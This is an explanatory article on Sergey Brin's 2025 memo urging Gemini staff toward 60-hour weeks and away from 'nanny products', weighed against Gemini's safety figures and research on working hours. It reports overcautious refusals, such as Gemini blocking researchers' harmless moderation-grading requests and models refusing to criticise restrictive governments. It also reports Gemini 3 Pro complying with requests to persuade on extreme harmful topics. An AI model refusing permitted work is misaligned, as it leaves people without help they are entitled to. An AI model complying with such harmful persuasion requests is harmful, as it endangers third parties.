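# Sergey Brin's February 2025 memo to Google's Gemini staff

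## What the memo said and how it became public

On 26 February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin posted a memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. It went to hundreds of people in Google DeepMind, which the memo abbreviates to GDM. It has fewer than 500 words, with a short opening followed by nine headed points, most of them ordinary advice about running an engineering group.

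Three claims in Brin's memo are still in dispute: that about 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity", that "the final race to AGI is afoot", and that Google could not keep making "nanny products", meaning products that refuse or deflect too many requests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though Li (2025) pointed out in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’* that the industry has no agreed definition of it.

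### Publication

Brin posted the memo internally on the evening of Wednesday 26 February. The next day, The New York Times published a report by Nico Grant, based on a copy the paper had viewed. The headline was "Google's Sergey Brin Urges Workers to the Office 'at Least' Every Weekday", as reprinted a day later in the blog post *Sergey Brin Says Google Could Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Grant quoted Brin on office attendance, 60-hour weeks, colleagues who do the minimum, the race to AGI and using Google's own AI to write code. A Google spokeswoman declined to comment.

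Grant's report does not mention filters or include the phrase "nanny products". The coverage that drew on it also left out filters, including Li's article for 9to5Google and Ma's (2025) Fortune article, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. For a day, the public story was about working hours and office attendance.

That changed on Friday 28 February, when Alex Heath printed the full text in Command Line, his newsletter for The Verge, under the headline The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Heath wrote that the closing point on filters stood out to him most. Later reports took the line from him: PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* credited it to The Verge. (PYMNTS dated Heath's piece to Saturday 1 March, but Heath wrote that the Times had broken the story "yesterday", which puts him on the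 Friday.)

The dispute over filtering therefore rests on one outlet's text, but there is good reason to trust it. Where the Times and The Verge quote the same passages, the wording agrees almost exactly, and the differences look like copy-editing. The Times has "coders" and "weekday" where The Verge has "coder" and "week day". Both newsrooms seem to have had the same document, though only one chose to print the last three sentences.

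### Brin's position in February 2025

Brin held no executive post when he wrote the memo. Alphabet (2019), Google's parent company, announced on 3 December 2019 that he was stepping down as its president and Larry Page as its chief executive, and that Sundar Pichai, already head of Google, would run both companies. Brin and Page stayed on as shareholders and board members. In their farewell letter they compared themselves to proud parents, "offering advice and love, but not daily nagging".

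According to the Times, Brin returned to Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, to help the company regain its lead in AI. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a transcript of a public talk, Brin describes an earlier return. He says he retired about a month before the pandemic, planning to study physics in cafés. The cafés closed, and he felt himself "spiraling". Once a few employees were going back to the office, he joined them, occasionally at first and then more and more to work on what became Gemini. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT's release led him to go from occasional visits to regular work.

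By the summer of 2023, Brin was in the office several times a week working on Gemini, Heath reported that August in *Why Google’s co-founder left retirement to work on AI*. He also held weekly discussions of new research with employees and was involved in some hiring, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

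Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had formal authority over the memo's readers. (He has since become chair and handed the running of the division to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a change that he and Pichai announced in August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.) Heath thought it remarkable that the memo came from Brin rather than Hassabis. Coming from Hassabis, it would have been a manager's instruction, whereas Brin could formally only advise the staff.

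His advice still carried weight, mainly because of his voting power at Alphabet. The company's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists Brin as a director since 1998, a member of the board's Executive Committee alongside Page and Pichai, and an "employee director" with total pay of one dollar for 2024. He held 42.4% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary Class A shares. That gave him 25.2% of all votes. Page had 27.1%, so the two founders together controlled 52.3%, enough to decide who sits on the board and therefore who runs the company. Brin has kept up the pressure since the memo. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that Brin had recently urged key AI staff to go all in on Gemini.

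### The nine points

Brin began by noting that the Gemini program and GDM were two years old and that the staff should be proud of them. He wrote that competition had since "accelerated immensely" and that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race" but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Li took the ingredients to be the coding and long hours mentioned later in the memo. But Brin's sentence reads as though Google already had the ingredients and needed to work harder and better with them.

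Brin's first point was "Code matters most". He expected AGI to arrive through "takeoff", when AI does the work of improving AI, which researchers usually call recursive self-improvement. Much of that work is programming, so he ranked Gemini's coding ability above its other abilities. He said this ability had to extend to "1p code" (first-party code), the software Google writes for itself. A model can do well on public programming tests and still be little help in a large private codebase with its own tools and conventions. He wanted the staff to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using their own product.

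"In my experience", Brin wrote, "about 60 hours a week" was the sweet spot for productivity. Most headlines dropped the qualifier. He cited no study and set no quota. He treated the figure as a peak, with productivity falling on either side, and wrote that people who put in a lot more "can burn out or lose creativity".

Brin's criticism of those who work less was narrower than some reports suggested. Ma wrote that he was "calling out those who work less" than 60 hours. Brin mentioned without comment that "a number of folks" work less than that, and called only the "small number" who do the bare minimum "unproductive" and "highly demoralizing to everyone else". He also gave no daily figure; Heath and others calculated the twelve-hour day they mentioned by dividing 60 hours by five days.

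Brin argued that people communicate far better in person than over "gve", as The Verge printed it. This is probably a slip for GVC, a Google abbreviation for video conferencing. He wrote that people working on the same thing should sit together, and that reporting lines should cross as few countries, cities and buildings as possible. He worded the sentence about attendance as a recommendation, beginning it with "I recommend".

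The recommendation did not change Google's rule, which the Times reported as at least three days a week in the office. Other large employers had gone further. Amazon had ordered its corporate staff back five days a week from the start of 2025, which may be why readers were quick to take Brin's note as an order too. *Google's Sergey Brin Urges Workers To the Office at Least Every Weekday* (2025), a summary of the Times story on the technology forum Slashdot, called it a "directive". Gizmodo's *Google Calls More Remote Staff Back to Office—or Else* reported that Brin had said employees "should work 60 hours a week in-office", which combines two separate points and extends them from the Gemini staff to all employees.

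At the time, Google was enforcing its rule of three days a week in the office. The same Gizmodo article, citing CNBC, described remote staff in two divisions, Technical Services and People Operations, who had to start coming in three days a week or take a voluntary exit. Fortune also described a crackdown on workers who avoided the three-day requirement. Google told Fortune that some teams would have to come in more often, but would not say which. In December 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez still gave the company's policy as three days.

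Brin later said in the Stanford talk that people work better together in person, but only up to a certain scale, and that one group of a hundred people doesn't need to be in the same place as another.

**Organization.** This is a single sentence, asking for clear responsibility and for well-functioning groups in which managers and technical leaders share the leadership.

Brin wanted the simplest method that works. His example was prompting, which means steering a finished model with written instructions. If prompting works, he wrote, nobody should "posttrain a separate model", which means giving a copy of the model another round of training for one purpose. He also named "lora" as a complexity to avoid. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way of customizing a model that takes less computation, because engineers leave its existing numerical weights alone and train a small set of additional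 ones. Engineers still have to test and maintain each customized version. Brin's ideal was one training recipe and one model that people could prompt for different uses.

On excellence, Brin wrote that everything the staff build should work and be good, including things customers never see, such as an "eval" (a test of a model's abilities), a data source, a dashboard or a message in an internal tool.

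**Speed.** This point was more about the speed of software than the pace of staff. Brin wanted fast products, models and internal tools, and complained about waiting 20 minutes to run "a bit of python on borg". Python is a programming language, and Borg is the system that schedules jobs across machines in Google's data centers. Twenty minutes is a long wait for a small script, and a researcher who tries many small ideas in a day has to wait each time.

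Training a large model takes so much time and computing power that a team can try only a few ideas that way. Brin therefore asked staff to test many ideas quickly on small models. They would then try the promising ones on progressively larger models, and he thought an advantage that grew with model size would be excellent evidence that the idea was sound.

He warned that teams working mostly at full size drift into minor tweaking and "overfitting to evals", which means adjusting a model until its test scores rise even though it is no better at anything else. He also warned of "checkpoint sniping", which presumably means picking whichever copy of the model saved during training happens to score best. His later remarks at Stanford help explain these warnings. He said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI over the past decade than bigger computers had, and he called computing power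 the dessert that comes after the main course.

In the three-sentence passage that gave The Verge its headline, Brin wrote that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He said its products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", and that it needed to build capable products and "trust our users". A filter usually means a check, separate from the model, that blocks or alters a request or an answer. A product punts when it declines or deflects a request instead of answering it.

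Brin did not name a filter, give an example of a punt or identify a product. He also did not separate everyday content rules from safeguards against severe misuse. "Punts of various kinds" could cover a chatbot's refusal to discuss a common medicine or its refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The company's own rules would normally allow an answer about the medicine, so that refusal would be unjustified, but they would forbid instructions for making the nerve agent.

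Heath read the passage as Brin "seemingly" pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails. The hedge was right, because Brin used neither "guardrails" nor "safety" anywhere in the memo. He did not say whether staff should keep or drop protections against dangerous uses.

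## Whether Gemini was filtered too heavily

Brin had complained about Google's caution before he wrote the memo. In September 2024 he said, in All-In Summit's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), that Google had in effect invented language models with its paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, and had then been "too timid to deploy them". He thought this was partly because a company as big as Google has more to lose. He granted that Google had "a lot of good reasons" to hold back, since the models make mistakes and say embarrassing things. But he considered the technology close to magic, and he thought Google had to be "willing to have some embarrassments", tell people that the product would sometimes get things badly wrong, and let them find uses for it.

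(A blunter line from that interview, that Google's conservatism "can't rule the day", is the interviewer's. He was retelling a story in which Brin pushed engineers to release Gemini's coding ability. Brin replied that he didn't remember the specifics but wasn't surprised.)

Brin returned to the subject in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. According to Stanford eCorner's transcript, he said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and OpenAI took the opportunity. He also said that people supervise AI systems anyway because the systems are still "periodically dumb". When he asks one about his health or an unfamiliar subject, he said, he expects a decent overview that is perhaps 80% or 90% right.

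This is a reasonable case for trusting users. An adult who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes can check a flawed answer, but can't do anything with a refusal. A company that judges its product by its most embarrassing output will also tend to withhold many answers that people would have found useful.

However, both remarks about timidity concern the years before ChatGPT, when Google was deciding whether to release a chatbot at all. Brin was not talking about Gemini's filters in 2025. The danger he had in mind was also mostly embarrassment to Google, not injury to other people.

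Google's own documentation provides better support for the memo's complaint. In the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, Google DeepMind wrote that its new models would engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". These included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was in use when Brin wrote the memo. Google also listed tone as the new model's main safety limitation, because its answers could still seem "preachy".

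Gemini still blocked some harmless requests after the memo. Lantern, which collects research findings on online censorship, describes an example from *Dual Standards*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots moderate content. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of two responses was more heavily moderated, and it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the whole task.

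### The case for keeping the filters

If Heath was right that Brin wanted guardrails removed, critics can object that the person at risk from a request is often someone other than the user.

Google's content rules list six kinds of material that Gemini should not produce: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide or instructions for real-world harm, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Several of these rules mainly protect people other than the user. For example, a man who asks for help harassing a former partner may be competent to judge the answer, but his competence doesn't protect her from harassment.

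Other rules protect users from their own requests when they may be in no state to judge them. Brin's argument depends on users being able to notice a bad answer and discard it. Children and people in a suicidal crisis often can't, so a warning that the product makes mistakes gives them little protection.

Both sides can accept each other's examples. Brin's argument is strongest when competent adults ask ordinary questions, and the critics' argument is strongest when the possible harm is severe or vulnerable people are involved.

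### What can stop an answer

"Filters and punts" covers several mechanisms, and an engineer who wants fewer refusals has to know which one is responsible.

Gemini may decline a request because of how it was trained, without any check outside the model. Google DeepMind removes some harmful material from the training data, then trains the model further on example conversations and on feedback about its answers.

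System instructions come next. These are written directions that a company or developer gives the model before the user's conversation begins, and they can include avoiding a topic. Their effect can be large. SpeechMap, an open research project that tests whether models will help with controversial speech, recorded a score of 77.5% for a version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI changed the system instructions to reduce refusals, the score rose to 94.1%.

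Separate filters check the request, the answer or both. A typical filter estimates how likely the text is to be harmful and blocks it if that estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for developers building on Google's models, describes filters that developers cannot configure and content filters whose thresholds they can set for common types of harm. Developers can also use a Gemini model as a filter for cases that need more context than a simple score captures.

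Two products built on the same Gemini model can refuse different things. A developer can loosen the adjustable filters, while somebody using the Gemini app gets the settings Google chose. The user usually can't tell whether a refusal came from training, an instruction or a filter. Fixing a refusal by retraining the model takes far more work than editing an instruction or changing a filter's threshold.

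### Why both sides can cite the same filter

A hypothetical example shows why a filter's threshold is hard to set. Suppose Gemini receives 5,000 harmful requests and 995,000 harmless ones. A strict filter stops 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. A looser filter stops 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Strict filter | Looser filter |
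|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests blocked | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Harmful requests let through | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,900 | 4,975 |
| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 82% | 59% |

The strict filter wrongly blocks only one harmless request in fifty, but about four in five of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Someone in Brin's position can fairly call that a nanny product, and a critic can fairly reply that the looser filter lets through three times as many harmful requests.

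Loosening the filter lets through 14,925 more harmless requests and 1,000 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Refusing fifteen people a recipe for a strong cocktail would probably matter less than giving one person working instructions for a poison. If the "harmful" answer is only a rude joke, the fifteen refusals could easily matter more. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of harm. Engineers can also build a more accurate filter, which could reduce both kinds of mistake.

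### The image failure of February 2024

A year before the memo, users found that Gemini's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. Google paused the feature, and Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value amid a largely right-wing backlash, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Pichai told staff that the images had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

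Brin discussed the episode soon afterwards at AGI House in San Francisco. "We definitely messed up", he said, and blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing". He added that Google did not yet know why its model leaned left in many cases, but had not intended it. He said rival models would also produce strange, far-left answers if people tested them deeply enough. He estimated that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the cases Google had covered.

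These images are weak evidence about filters, because the complaint was that Gemini answered with false pictures, not that something blocked the answer. They are a fair example of a product failing users who made an ordinary request, and people who think Google meddles too much with its products often cite them. Brin's own explanation also suggests a need for more checking before release, which is hard to reconcile with his later advice to release the technology and accept some embarrassment.

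### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April 2025, seven weeks after the memo. In Google's tests, the rate at which its answers broke the company's content rules was higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 4.1 percentage points for text prompts and 9.6 points for images. The version that went on general release did worse, at 8.7 and 12.9 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash.

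Some accounts misreported these numbers. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its AI incidents database, reports that the preview produced "4.1% more unsafe text". But Google DeepMind's card gave the changes in percentage points without the starting rates, so readers can't calculate the relative increase. A rise from 1% to 5.1% would make violations about five times as common, while a rise from 20% to 24.1% would make them about a fifth more common.

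Google measured all this with automated tests, in which software decides whether an answer breaks the rules. It said staff had reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The real violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. Evaluators outside the development team ran separate tests and found safety "similar" to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, including on child safety.

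That reply is plausible, but Google grouped false positives with real, minor violations and didn't say how many of each it had found. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the regression was largely a measurement error or the model really had become looser.

There is some reason to think that it had. Google said it had focused on getting Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions, and the preview scored 30.1 points higher than its predecessor on a test of following instructions safely. A model that follows instructions better will probably also comply with more requests that it should decline. Google described fewer incorrect refusals and some additional violations in fiction, which looks much like the effect of the looser filter in the invented example.

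It also looks much like what Brin had asked for, but the timing does little to show that he caused it. The model's training data ran to January 2025, so Google had probably begun work on it before he posted the memo. His advice could have affected only the later stages, and Google has not said that it did.

### Refusals and violations in later models

With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google began reporting unjustified refusals, meaning refusals of requests that its own rules allow. This measure is closer to Brin's complaint, and it replaced the instruction-following score in the table of safety results. Google tests for these refusals with "borderline" prompts, which sound risky but have an acceptable answer.

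The figures below are changes in percentage points from each model's predecessor. For both violations and refusals, a plus sign means a worse result.

| Model | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | +9.6 | Not in the table |
| 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 | Not in the table |
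| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | No change | +0.84 |

The refusal figure for Gemini 3 Pro can be read in two ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the test as measuring the "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that a higher score is better. But the card for a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), marks the same test "Lower is better". If the sign means the same thing in both cards, Gemini 3 Pro declined more acceptable requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

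On that reading, Google's leading model became stricter in the nine months after the memo, at least with text. It broke the rules much less often and made somewhat more unjustified refusals. Google still described such refusals as "low" but did not give the rate. This result counts against the view that the memo began a steady loosening of Gemini.

The changes since then have been small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports that text violations rose by 0.10 points over Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor on both text violations and refusals. Google expects some variation in its automated results and called the two models similar, which seems fair given that the changes were about one point.

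These figures can't be combined into a trend, because Google revises the tests between model cards and warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. It also compares Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper, with other Flash models, and Pro models with other Pro models. Each row shows only whether one model did better or worse than another on a particular version of the test, not how much Gemini has changed since Brin wrote the memo.

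Google described its protections for Gemini 4 in a longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers training, safeguards that run while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts, and "trusted access", which includes the Fairwind Program. Trusted access usually means that a company gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. This is narrower than the memo's "trust our users", but it means the company doesn't have to apply the same setting to a security researcher and an anonymous stranger.

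### Children

The argument for trusting users is weakest when the user is a child. In spring 2025, while the preview's results were circulating, Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls. It warned that Gemini could make mistakes and show children content they might not want to see, according to the OECD entry. Brin had recommended the same sort of candor in 2024, but here a parent has to read the warning and act on it.

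Google applies additional tests for child safety. Specialists from outside the development team try to provoke bad answers, and a model has to meet thresholds set by child-protection experts before launch. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash both met them. These tests are a better guide to the risk for children than the general violation rates, which combine many kinds of content. But neither model card gives the thresholds or the scores, so parents can't check whether the standard is strict enough.

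### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside Google who compared Gemini with its rivals place it around the middle for openness on contentious speech. SpeechMap ranked Google seventh of 19 developers, ahead of OpenAI in 16th place and Anthropic in 18th. The ranking averages each developer's recent models and gives the newest the most weight, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash was more open than Gemini 2.0 Flash. That comparison would bear most directly on Google's regression.

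The Future of Free Speech, a research group, ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash fourth of eight models for openness on contested social and political issues. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 third, almost the reverse of how SpeechMap rated those two companies. Such rankings depend on which questions the testers ask, what they count as a refusal, and how the answers are graded. SpeechMap uses an AI model to judge the answers, and when it changed that model in a later update, it had to analyze the effect on its scores.

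The Future of Free Speech also found that refusals across the industry had fallen since 2024. If so, Google was moving with its competitors, and Gemini could have become more open without Brin's memo. Tests that count only outright refusals do not measure another behavior the group noticed, in which some models redirect a user without openly refusing. This is close to what Brin called a punt.

Some of the remaining refusals are hard to defend. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. These are averages over all ten models, so they don't establish how Gemini behaves. But they show that over-caution does more than annoy people, since it gave the most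 protection to the governments that tolerate the least criticism.

The most serious evidence against the claim that Gemini was filtered too heavily comes from Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even without a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's protections).

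In Google's own tests, the same model's text violations had fallen by 10.4 points. Both results can be correct, because Google's figure is an average over a broad set of prompts, and a model can improve on that average while failing badly on a narrow group of extreme requests. Google's tests may also have included few requests for persuasion.

Brin was therefore probably right that Gemini refused too much, but critics were also right to worry about what else would get through if Google loosened all its filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked researchers who were only grading moderation decisions, while Gemini 3 Pro would argue for things that its main rivals almost always refused to argue for. Loosening every filter would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but preventing the harmful arguments requires stricter limits on a small class of requests.

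## Whether 60 hours a week is the most productive

Brin based the figure only on his own experience, and he also warned about burnout, lost creativity and colleagues who do the minimum. He did not say whether "productivity" meant output per hour or per week. A tired engineer can get less done per hour and still get more done over the week. The quality of a tired person's decisions is a separate question, which Brin touched on only in his remark about creativity.

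### The case for long weeks

If two companies are close to the same breakthrough and the first to reach it takes most of the reward, total output matters more than output per hour. The last ten hours of the week are then worth working even if they yield half as much as the first ten. This may help explain the long hours at the largest AI companies. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025, puts them at 80 to 100 a week.

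A company also can't easily replace one researcher's extra 20 hours with a part-time colleague, who would first have to learn the code and the history of the experiments. Hospitals face a similar problem when nurses change shifts. *Using an Innovative Data Warehouse to Determine Nurse Staffing Indicators* reports no significant link between overtime and medication errors, and hypothesizes that long stretches of work may prevent harmful interruptions in care. But it also acknowledges evidence linking weeks of more than 40 hours to more frequent errors.

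Someone who earns a very large salary and could quickly find another job is in a better position than most workers to accept long hours.

### Objections from staff and the press

Some Google employees told Heath that it was ironic to hear this from Brin, who had retired with Page in 2019, just before the AI boom. But Brin had been working on Gemini regularly since 2023, which partly answers their criticism, and Hassabis called his return "fantastic", as Fortune (2026) reported. Brin's absence affects his standing to ask for long hours, but not whether 60 is the right number.

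Press critics focused on what the staff were building. Wilkins, in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, argued that the technology was meant to replace the workers making it, and Windows Central's *The final race to AGI is afoot* made the same point. Gizmodo likened Brin to a manager who asks a senior employee to train a cheaper replacement, but also gave the opposing view, that AI will create more work for engineers because companies will build things they had no time for before. If the critics are right, staff have a reason to refuse the extra hours even if 60 hours a week is the most productive.

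Wilkins also doubted that the recommendation was really optional, because critics had accused Google of unfair performance reviews that led to arbitrary layoffs. Employees who fear for their jobs find it harder to ignore a suggestion from a founder who holds a quarter of the votes.

Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) summarized a more basic objection to routine long weeks from the computer science professor Cal Newport. He calls them "pseudo-productivity", meaning that managers count visible activity, such as time at a desk, because they can't easily measure results.

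### Output in British munitions factories

In the First World War, the British government suspended limits on working hours in munitions factories, and a committee on workers' health sent investigators to study how hours affected output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyzes their records. Its main dataset has 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups in one large factory, made up of 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths, all making parts for fuzes. Their average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week, not counting meals, sickness and other lost time. Most munitions workers were paid by the piece, so the factories kept careful counts of what they made.

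Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, and each hour beyond that added less than the one before. In Pencavel's fitted curve, the additional output is 126.1*h* − 4.53*h*², where *h* is the number of hours beyond 49 and output is measured in units of the factory's output index. One more hour therefore adds about 126.1 − 9.07*h*, which reaches zero at roughly 63 hours a week.

The table applies that curve, treating output below 49 hours as strictly proportional to hours. Total output and output per hour are both set to 100 for a 50-hour week. The last column compares the output added by one more hour with the output of an hour in a short week.

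| Weekly hours | Total output | Output per hour | Yield of one more hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 80 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 93% |
| 56 | 109 | 97 | 50% |
| 60 | 111 | 93 | 21% |
| 63 | 112 | 89 | about 0 |
| 70 | 108 | 77 | −51% |

For these workers, 60 hours a week is close to the peak if Brin meant total output, but not if he meant output per hour, which was higher at 50 hours or fewer. Going from 50 to 60 hours takes 20% more time and yields about 11% more output.

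Even that gain is uncertain. A simpler curve that Pencavel fitted to weeks of 49 hours or more implies a gain of only about 3%. Other versions peak somewhere between 64 and 68 hours. He cautiously concluded that output above 60 hours is not very sensitive to hours.

A second set of records supports Brin's claim more. Among 43 women doing heavy work on shells, output rose almost in line with hours up to the longest week observed, 63 hours. However, more than half of them worked 45 hours or fewer, so the records provide less evidence about long weeks than about short ones.

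Losing Sunday as a rest day also cut output by about 10% when weekly hours were held constant. Seven ten-hour days produced slightly less than six eight-hour days, despite taking 22 more hours. Staff could work Brin's 60 hours in five 12-hour weekdays and keep the weekend free, but he recommended attendance "at least" on weekdays and didn't mention rest.

Diminishing returns probably apply to AI research too, but these numbers can't be applied to it directly. A researcher's output is harder to count than a factory's fuzes, since a researcher may have one valuable idea in a month and none in the next. Mental work could become unproductive well before 49 hours, or someone absorbed in a problem could stay productive for longer. Pencavel also noted that people too ill to work dropped out of the records, so the data may understate the harm from long hours.

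Pencavel compared adjacent weeks in a follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), and argued that a long week can leave people too little time to recover, so their later work suffers. This weakens the argument that long hours make sense because the contest is short and decisive. A team may gain from two weeks of long hours before a launch, but Brin set no end date for his recommendation, and the race he called "final" was still going 21 months later.

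### Health and judgment

The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization jointly estimated that 745,194 deaths in 2016 were attributable to working at least 55 hours a week. Their paper, *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), pooled earlier studies and found that people who worked those hours had a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who worked 35 to 40. They also had a 17% higher risk of dying from ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood.

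Expert reviewers found sufficient evidence of harm only for weeks of 55 hours or more. For weeks of 49 to 54 hours, they judged the evidence limited for stroke and inadequate for heart disease. Brin's 60-hour week is therefore in the range where they found sufficient evidence of harm, while a 50-hour week is not clearly harmful.

These are relative risks, and the absolute risk to a healthy 30-year-old engineer is small. If 10 in 10,000 such people would otherwise have a stroke over some period, a 35% increase would make it 13 or 14. The underlying studies measured disease rather than productivity, and they observed people instead of assigning them hours. Researchers adjusted for age, sex and social position, but other differences between the groups may remain.

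Long hours may impair judgment before they reduce output. This matters for AI safety work, where a tired reviewer might miss a worrying test result and let a model be released on schedule. The available evidence comes mainly from medicine. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, which is about radiologists who work at night, reports that sleep loss slows thinking, impairs memory and can make people persist with a failing approach. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes nurses who made more conservative decisions the longer they had gone without a break. It is unclear which decision would count as conservative in an AI company, because a tired team could play safe either by delaying a launch or by keeping to the agreed date.

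Pencavel cited a study of more than ten thousand American workers in which the injury rate was 23% higher among those working at least 60 hours a week and 37% higher among those working at least 12 hours a day. Injury rates are a rough sign of lapses in attention, but they also depend on the job.

The concern about safety work is reasonable, but it rests on analogy, because none of this evidence is directly about people who test or oversee AI models. A 60-hour week also doesn't necessarily involve night work or lost sleep.

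### Software staff and the office

Research on software developers supports Brin's concern with morale more than his 60-hour figure. Weichbroth, Lotysz and Wrobel surveyed 88 developers for *A survey on the impact of emotions on the productivity* (2025) and found that those in a better emotional state rated themselves as much more productive. The association was so strong (a coefficient of 0.893, where 1 would be close to a perfect match) that the two sets of questions may partly have measured the same thing. The survey can't show whether good moods cause good work or the reverse. If morale does affect productivity, exhaustion could damage morale as easily as an idle colleague could.

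Google's public case for office attendance was much like Brin's. In *Google is demanding some remote workers move within 50 miles*, Nolan (2025) quoted a spokesperson who called in-person collaboration important to "how we innovate and solve complex problems". The company gave Fortune no measurements with that statement. Nolan also reported that some experts suspect employers use office mandates to encourage resignations.

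Sitting together is plausible advice for a small team whose members need quick answers from one another, but it is harder to follow in a division split between London and California. If managers reduce reporting lines across countries, as Brin wanted, one office may lose influence to the other. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that some London staff felt this was happening by August 2026. Google denied that power was moving to its California headquarters, and Nolan does not link any such shift to the memo.

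### Working hours across AI companies

Brin's figure soon looked moderate for the industry. In August 2025, *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) reported that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI start-ups. Fortune (2025) discussed the memo alongside "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week that became popular in China and is now illegal there. The start-up Sonatic advertised on-site work seven days a week, with free housing.

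Only a small group seems to work the most extreme hours. In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) described a "relentless grind" among core researchers and executives. Axios noted that such people were in very high demand and that some earned seven figures.

Later accounts suggest that some staff had little choice about the work. In August 2026 the BBC interviewed current and former staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* cited a former OpenAI employee who reported working at least 70 hours most weeks. A former Meta employee said the company moved people onto AI teams and that anyone who objected had to quit. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, another summary of the BBC report, sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes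 lasted several weeks. People who agree to such interviews may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, so we can't infer the average working week from their accounts.

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, resigned in July 2026 and told colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up required, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026). She cited prolonged stress and health problems but did not name an illness, so her case can't establish that long hours made her ill.

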